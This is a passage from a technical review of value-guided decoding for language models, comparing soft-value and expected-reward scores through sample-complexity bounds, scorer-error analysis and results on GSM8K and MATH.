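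The factor A also makes the bound very loose. The number of rounds that guarantees a given average shortfall contains a factor of A², which is ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The theorem shows that the method converges, but not how much data it needs. Brantley and colleagues point out that their own bound avoids this factor because it treats each response as a single choice.

### Whether exponential costs are unavoidable

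An upper bound that grows exponentially with λ could just reflect a weak proof. Liu distinguishes problems where exponential growth is unavoidable from those where it isn't. Liu cites lower bounds showing that the number of samples must grow exponentially with λH when the environment has unknown random transitions and the target is the exact distribution of trajectories weighted by exponentiated reward. Here H is the effective number of steps, and the reward per step is at most 1.

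The usual KL-regularised objective, which cannot change the environment's randomness, is much cheaper in the same environments. Liu proves that, up to logarithmic factors, it takes

K H³ / (ε max{ε, 1/λ})

samples to come within ε of the optimum, where K is now the number of state-action pairs and ε is small. Under strong guidance the count stops depending on λ altogether. In a small simulated environment, estimates of the exponentially weighted distribution stayed far from the truth until the number of samples per pair was of order e^(λH/2), while eight samples per pair were enough for the KL-regularised policy.

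This exponential lower bound doesn't cover deterministic text generation, because there are no random transitions to learn and the exponentially weighted distribution is π*. When tool outputs are random, however, the short formula gives the wrong target, as shown earlier, and Liu's result means that this target can also be exponentially harder to learn than the right one.

*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies a related objective built on exponentiated rewards. Its analysis contains the factor (e^x − 1)²/e^x, where x is λ times the largest total reward. This is four times the largest squared coefficient of variation that exp(λr) can have when r lies between 0 and that largest reward, so the same rare high rewards make learning difficult.

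Some soft values in text take many samples to learn even when the lower bound does not apply. If a prefix has a success probability of e^(−λ), the optimal policy gives it about twice the weight of a prefix that cannot succeed. With only the base model's continuations to sample from, it would take about e^λ of them to expect a single success, or 22,000 at λ = 10. A network can need fewer only if it learns from other prefixes to recognise the promising one.

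### Errors under strong guidance

The sampler multiplies every score by λ, so a fixed error in either score distorts the sampling distribution more as guidance gets stronger. A lemma in Liu bounds this effect when λ times the range of the errors among the candidates is at most 1. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without the errors is then at most 0.72λ² times the variance of the errors. For errors of +0.05 and −0.05 in equal proportion, the bound is 0.007 nats per token at λ = 2 and 0.18 nats at λ = 10.

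Suppose the true chance of success is 50% and the network predicts 55%. Base-value guidance then gets the log-odds wrong by 0.5 at λ = 10 and by 2.5 at λ = 50. If we convert the same prediction to a soft value, the error is 0.095 at both strengths, because under strong guidance it depends only on the ratio of the predicted probability to the true one. The error in a soft score does not always stay fixed, however.

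Errors also accumulate over a response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position, and a response passes if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a small factor. A 10% overestimate raises the probability of a at each position from 50% to 52.4%. All the responses still pass, but after 400 letters their distribution differs from π* by a total variation distance of about 0.37, where 1 would mean no overlap. The distance grows with the square root of the length until it approaches 1.

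In the second example, the score reflects each token's effect one step late. Every candidate therefore gets the same score, which gives no guidance even though it is always within a factor of two of the correct multiplier. The base value would fail in the same way if it had the same delay.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB that can delete tokens as well as add them. It weights each possible next token by its base probability times its estimated multiplier, and weights deleting the last token by the current prefix's estimated multiplier. The sampler can therefore undo a bad choice that only later estimates reveal. If the final reward is exact and the estimates are always within a constant factor of their true values, the distribution of finished responses converges to π*.

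The method is slow because, with exact values, it is as likely to delete a token as to add one partway through a response. The number of steps grows at least with the square of the response length, which for 500 tokens is 250,000, ignoring constant factors. The practical version stops at the first complete response. When a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, this version had an error of 70 in the distribution of lengths, compared with 92 for ordinary token-level sampling, but it did not improve the distribution of data types.

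Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate, even without backtracking, if the scores are the exact values for some other reward. Scores taken from the log-ratio of a tuned model to its untuned version have this property, since any such pair defines a reward. Scores from a network that predicts each prefix's value separately generally don't.

### Accuracy where guidance leads

A scorer trained only on base-model responses has few training examples of the text that strong guidance produces. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, strong guidance makes correct solutions up to 100 times as common as in the training data.

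A scorer's average accuracy on base-model text can be misleading. Suppose its mean squared error on such text is 0.001, and all of the error falls on the 1% that leads to correct solutions, which is the kind of text guidance will produce. The mean squared error on that 1% is 0.1, so the root-mean-square error there is about 0.32.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond simple samplers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation of π* given only a low average relative error on base-model text, or only a low mean squared error in the soft value. Their guarantee for VGB requires the estimated multipliers to be accurate on average over the prefixes that π* reaches. The guided openings in Q♯ shift its training data toward those prefixes.

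Guidance also favors tokens whose scores are too high. If 20 equally good tokens have scores with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.05, the highest score is too high by 0.09 on average, and strong guidance will usually pick that token. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes the same problem in search methods, where relying heavily on a verifier's scores can lead to over-optimistic choices and a wider search may not improve the result.

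Steering fewer tokens gives scorer errors fewer chances to affect the response. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports that steering only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the base model was most uncertain gave the best balance of reward and computation, and that steering more tokens sometimes lowered the reward. Scorer errors could explain the lower reward, but so could drifting too far from the base model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

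## What the experiments show

Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores most directly, using each to guide Llama models on mathematics problems. Soft-value guidance was slightly more accurate in every setting and stayed much closer to the base model. But the two methods may have differed in more than the score.

### Both scores on mathematics problems

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. The base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The scorer was a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. It was trained on 90% of each training set, and the remaining 10% was used to choose settings.

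Zhou and colleagues tested on all of GSM8K's test problems and on 500 from MATH. They used λ = 10 for the soft value unless they stated otherwise. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely, and kept only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. These are the results for a single attempt at each problem:

| Test and base model | Base model | Base-value guidance | Soft-value guidance | KL, base-value | KL, soft-value |
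|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy between the two kinds of guidance are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 0.6 points is about eight problems, and the 1.4 points on MATH is seven. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, but if each method made one independent attempt per problem, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points in the first row and 3.2 in the last. Still, soft-value guidance was more accurate in all four rows. It was also more accurate in all four when they took the most common answer from eight attempts, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

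Base-value guidance had two to three times the KL divergence from the base model that soft-value guidance had, and its accuracy was slightly lower. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at equal λ would usually give, because soft-value guidance did better on both measures.

Zhou and colleagues also steered 70-billion-parameter Llama models on MATH, using only the soft value. The 1-billion-parameter scorer raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3's accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but its eight-attempt vote became slightly less accurate.

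### Both samplers were far from the optimum

In theory, both kinds of guidance gain at least 1/λ of reward for each nat of drift if their scores are exact, so the drift can be at most λ times the gain in accuracy. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, soft-value guidance gained 9.3 points, so at λ = 10 the limit is 0.93 nats, but the measured drift was 2.65 nats. For Llama 3.1 on MATH, the gain was 2.8 points, so the limit is 0.28 nats, but the measured drift was 8.69 nats.

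If the KL figures are totals for the whole response, as their size suggests, soft-value guidance did worse than no guidance on the objective it is meant to maximise. For Llama 3 on GSM8K at λ = 10, reward minus KL/λ is 0.69 for the unguided model and 0.52 for soft-value guidance. Some of the KL may come from the temperature and the cutoff, but they can't explain the accuracy of 78.4%. At λ = 10, exact soft-value guidance would succeed in more than 99% of attempts at any problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, so the shortfall mostly reflects errors in the scorer.

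The same network did better at choosing between finished solutions than at guiding tokens. Zhou and colleagues had the unguided model write eight solutions to each problem and kept the one the network scored highest. Accuracy was 85.9% for Llama 3 on GSM8K and 54.0% for Llama 3.1 on MATH, compared with 78.4% and 46.7% for token-level guidance. Picking one of eight samples can multiply a response's probability by at most eight, so the divergence from the unguided model is at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. This is probably less than the divergence under token-level guidance, but it requires generating eight times as many responses.

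Selecting one solution depends only on how the scores rank the solutions, so using the base value would give the same result. For someone who can generate eight samples, the choice between the base value and the optimal soft value mattered less in these experiments than whether the score was used to steer tokens or to select responses.

### What happened as guidance got stronger

Zhou and colleagues varied λ for both methods on GSM8K problems held out from training. At the same KL divergence from the base model, soft-value guidance was more accurate than base-value guidance. As λ increased, base-value guidance drifted rapidly from the base model, until its accuracy was lower than with no guidance. Soft-value guidance was much less sensitive to λ.

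Error in the scorer probably caused that collapse, since base-value guidance multiplies the error by λ. Exact base values could not have caused it, because with them the improvement guarantee holds at every λ, and with right-or-wrong rewards the success rate tends to 100% as λ grows.

Soft-value guidance is stable because, as explained earlier, its multiplier is nearly proportional to the predicted chance of success once λ is large. Raising λ further therefore does little additional harm when the prediction is wrong. This is an advantage of the soft value as a score for right-or-wrong rewards, and it holds even if the sampler does not come close to π*.

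The formula also predicts the direction of the KL results. When tokens differ only slightly in their predicted chance of success p, the drift at that position is roughly (λp)² times as large under strong base-value guidance as under soft-value guidance. At λ = 10 and p = 0.7, the factor is 49. This ratio holds whether or not the predictions are right.

The measured ratios of two to three are much lower than that. Zhou and colleagues might have run base-value guidance at a lower λ. Alternatively, much of the drift might come from the sampling settings both methods shared, or from prefixes with a low predicted chance of success, where the two scores respond about equally.

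### What else may have differed

In the paper's main text, Zhou and colleagues describe the baseline as guidance by the base model's expected reward. In the appendices, they explain how they trained the soft-value scorer for the mathematics problems, but not how they trained the baseline's scorer or chose its λ. They may have computed both scores from one network, or they may have followed the earlier methods more closely and trained the baseline's scorer by squared-error regression on a fixed set of base-model responses.

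Those choices matter, as their own ablations show. Here they kept the soft value as the score and changed one part of the training at a time, measuring accuracy on held-out problems:

| Training loss | Rounds of data | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| Classification loss | 1 | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Classification loss | 2 | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Together, the better loss and the second round added 2.1 points on held-out GSM8K problems and 3.1 on held-out MATH problems. On the corresponding tests, soft-value guidance beat base-value guidance by 0.6 and 1.4 points. If the baseline lacked both improvements, their absence could explain its entire deficit. The held-out problems were easier for the models than the test problems, so the gains and deficits aren't directly comparable, but the training effects are clearly large enough to affect the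 comparison between the two methods.

Other details had effects of similar size. Training on a single prefix from each response, instead of on every prefix after the base model took over, lowered performance by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. A network that scored the whole vocabulary in one pass did about one point worse than one that scored each candidate token separately.

The ablations measure only accuracy, so we can't tell from them how much the loss or the second round reduced drift. The main evidence that the score itself matters is therefore the KL differences, which agree with the formulas and are too large to be explained by chance.

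The way the training data was filtered could affect the two scores differently. Zhou and colleagues collected 16 responses to each question and discarded questions where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing this filter, and when it does, an average of 6.7% of its responses are correct. The scorer therefore learns to overestimate the chance of success on hard problems and, by the same reasoning, to underestimate it on easy ones.

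Strong soft-value guidance depends on the ratios between predicted chances of success, so inflating the predictions for all of a problem's tokens by a similar factor has little effect. Base-value guidance depends on the differences between them, so the same inflation acts like a larger λ. If the baseline used a network trained on the filtered data, it would have steered more strongly on difficult problems than its λ suggests.

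### A task on which the scores agree

Zhou and colleagues do describe the baseline's training for another task, the star graph. The prompt lists the edges of a graph in which several paths lead outwards from a central node, and names the node at the end of one path. The model has to write the path from the center to that node. Models trained to predict the next token learn the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that path to its end, so with five paths they are right 20% of the time.

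The base models were GPT-2 models that had learned this shortcut from 200,000 graphs. Zhou and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on another 200,000 graphs. Neither REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, nor a variant of DPO ever did better than the shortcut. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths, and its accuracy fell to zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that transformers have trouble unlearning the shortcut.

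Guidance with either score brought accuracy close to 100%. For this task, Zhou and colleagues describe both scorers as classifiers and report the same learning rate for each, so the comparison looks better matched than the one on mathematics.

The star graph experiment can't show which score is better, because the two scores are identical at the first step, which is the only real decision. The base model is certain to earn a reward of 1 after a correct first step and 0 after a wrong one, and when the reward is certain, the base value and the soft value are equal. At λ = 10, guidance with either score multiplies the odds of the correct first step against any other by about 22,000, which gives an accuracy of 99.98% with five equally likely paths.

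The task shows that a separate scorer can correct a mistake that persisted when researchers retrained the model, which supports token-level guidance in general. The graph would distinguish the two scores only if it offered a choice between a first step with a guaranteed, moderate reward and one whose reward depends on later steps.

### Soft values as training labels

Zhang and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. They trained reward models to score the steps of mathematical solutions and changed only how they computed the labels. As described earlier, they had a base model complete each solution 16 times from every step. They then compared three labels:

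- the share of correct completions, which estimates the base value and which they call a soft label, although it is not the soft value;
- the soft value of the 16 grades, at λ = 2 for one base model and λ = 10 for the other;
- 1 if any completion was correct and 0 otherwise, which they call a hard label.

The soft value approaches the share of correct completions as λ goes to zero, and it approaches the any-success label as λ grows.

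The reward models started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To test them, Zhang and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem and kept the one whose lowest-scoring step was highest. These are the accuracies on 500 MATH problems with 64 solutions each:

| Model writing the solutions | One attempt | Average label | Soft-value label | Any-success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 29.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% | 40.1% |
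| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 55.4% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 68.3% | 70.4% | 68.8% |

The first two models also generated the completions used to compute the labels, while the last two are stronger models that were not used to train the reward models. Soft-value labels did best for all four. On GSM8K, their lead over average labels was at most 1.1 points for the first two models, and average labels were slightly ahead with eight Mistral solutions per problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated most of these tests five times. The standard deviations for the MATH results above were 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the lead of 1.6 to 2.6 points over average labels is larger than the variation between runs.

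They also used the reward models to improve the models that wrote the solutions. For each question, they generated 16 solutions, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on the results. Because both models had already seen the GSM8K and MATH training problems, they added 12,500 new questions. Accuracy on a single attempt changed as follows:

| Model and test | Before | Average label | Soft-value label | Any-success label |
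|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.7% | 79.0% |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6% | 30.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82.0% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 42.8% | 42.8% | 44.7% | 43.8% |

### Why a different label can select a different answer

Both tests choose between finished solutions, where perfect scorers would make the same choices with average labels as with soft-value labels. Even the any-success label preserves the ranking in principle. A network trained on it learns the chance that at least one of 16 completions succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This chance also rises with p but levels off quickly, reaching 81% at p = 0.1 and 99.7% at p = 0.3.

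The gains must therefore come from how an imperfect network learns. One possible reason is that the label determines which differences the training loss emphasises. Going from no successes to one in 16 raises the average label by 0.06 and the soft value at λ = 10 by 0.72. Going from 12 successes to 16 raises the average label by 0.25 and the soft value by 0.03. A high λ therefore trains the network mainly to recognise steps from which nothing succeeds. This is useful when solutions are ranked by their lowest-scoring step, because a single fatal error spoils a solution.

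The two scores can also rank groups of steps differently when the network can't distinguish the steps within a group, because it then learns their average label. Suppose half the steps in one group always lead to a correct answer and the other half never do, while every step in a second group succeeds 40% of the time. The average expected-reward label is 0.50 for the first group and 0.40 for the second. At λ = 2, the average soft-value label is 0.50 for the first group and about 0.62 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

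This reversal is a side effect of averaging logarithms. If the network can't distinguish the steps in the first group, its best estimate of their chance of success is 50%. The soft value of a 50% chance is 0.72, so the correct soft value still ranks the first group higher. A network trained on soft-value labels may select better solutions, but its output is not exactly the soft value. The scorer of Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem because it learns the chance of success first and then converts it to a soft value.

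The training method affected accuracy more than the choice of label did. With soft-value labels, accuracy on Mistral's MATH solutions was 41.3% when Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model to predict a marker token after each step, and 36.8% when they trained it to output a number by regression. Under regression, average labels gave 34.2% and any-success labels gave 36.4%.

### The best λ for labels

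Zhang and colleagues also varied the λ used to compute the labels, training separate reward models for GSM8K and MATH. With 64 Mistral solutions per problem, the accuracies were:

| λ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 38.6% |
| 1 | 85.9% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 37.4% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 40.0% |
| 15 | 88.8% | 40.2% |
| 20 | 87.2% | 39.4% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rises to a peak at λ = 15, with 35 more correct answers than at λ = 0.1, and then falls. Zhang and colleagues put the best λ for MATH at 1 or 2, but the MATH results are weak evidence for any particular value. Accuracy there falls at λ = 5 and recovers by λ = 15, and the best and worst settings differ by 18 problems out of 500.

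If the best λ really is lower for MATH, that contradicts one of their arguments for the method. They argue in an appendix that exponentiating rewards strengthens the training signal when correct solutions are rare, which would make a high λ most useful on the harder problems.

Noise in the labels could explain the opposite result. If a sound step leads to a correct answer 5% of the time, all 16 completions fail in 44% of cases. At λ = 10, the step's label is 0 if all 16 fail and 0.72 if one succeeds. On GSM8K, where the Mistral model solves 78% of problems in one attempt, sound steps rarely have such a low chance of success, so 16 failures usually indicate a real mistake. On MATH, where it solves 29%, 16 failures often happen by chance after a sound step.

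In these experiments, λ controls the shape of the labels. It does not control how far a model drifts from its base model, and a λ that works well for labels may not work well for guidance. The sweep over λ also used the test problems, and the other two labels had no comparable setting to adjust, so the soft-value labels may have had a small advantage.

### An experiment that changes only the score

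No published experiment appears to have compared the two scores for token-level guidance while holding everything else fixed. *PITA* (2025) builds on the soft value and uses the same formula over base-model continuations as Zhou and colleagues. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* starts from the optimal policy's sampling rule but describes its value function as an estimate of expected future return, so it treats the two scores as the same.

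Graded rewards would be a more demanding test, because the two scores can then rank tokens differently. Liu and colleagues ran a suitable kind of experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter value network, varied λ, and plotted the reward model's score against KL divergence. But their method and the baselines they trained all estimate plain expected reward, and differ mainly in their training data and how each network learns.

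For right-or-wrong rewards, the missing experiment needs no new training. Both samplers use the same network, which predicts the chance of success p after each candidate token. One sampler multiplies the token's base probability by exp(λp), and the other multiplies it by 1 + p(e^λ − 1). The experimenter varies λ separately for each sampler and compares their accuracy at equal KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues' published code, which includes a folder for the mathematics experiments, would be a natural starting point.

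Several details would affect the result:

- **Sampling settings.** Both samplers should use a temperature of 1 and no cutoff, so that all the measured drift comes from guidance.
- **Training data.** If the network learns from guided openings, half should come from each sampler. Otherwise its predictions will be more accurate on the text that one of them tends to write.
- **Number of attempts.** With one attempt at each of 500 problems, the sampling error in the difference between two accuracies near 45% is about 3 points. With 64 attempts per problem it falls to 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect the differences in question.

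For graded rewards, the network would predict a distribution over ranges of reward. The experimenter would use the distribution's mean as the base value and compute the soft value from the same distribution. They would also train a second network to predict the mean directly, to check that this method doesn't put the base value at a disadvantage. The prompts should include cases where some tokens lead to much more varied rewards than others, since the two scores otherwise nearly agree.

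Repeating the test on very short responses would also help, because thousands of sampled continuations could replace the network and make both scores nearly exact. At equal KL divergence, exact soft values can't do worse than exact base values, so this version would measure how much reward soft values can add. If the advantage then disappeared with learned scores, scorer errors would be the cause. If it remained when both samplers used the same network, the results of Zhou and colleagues would be partly due to the soft value itself, not only to a better loss and more data.
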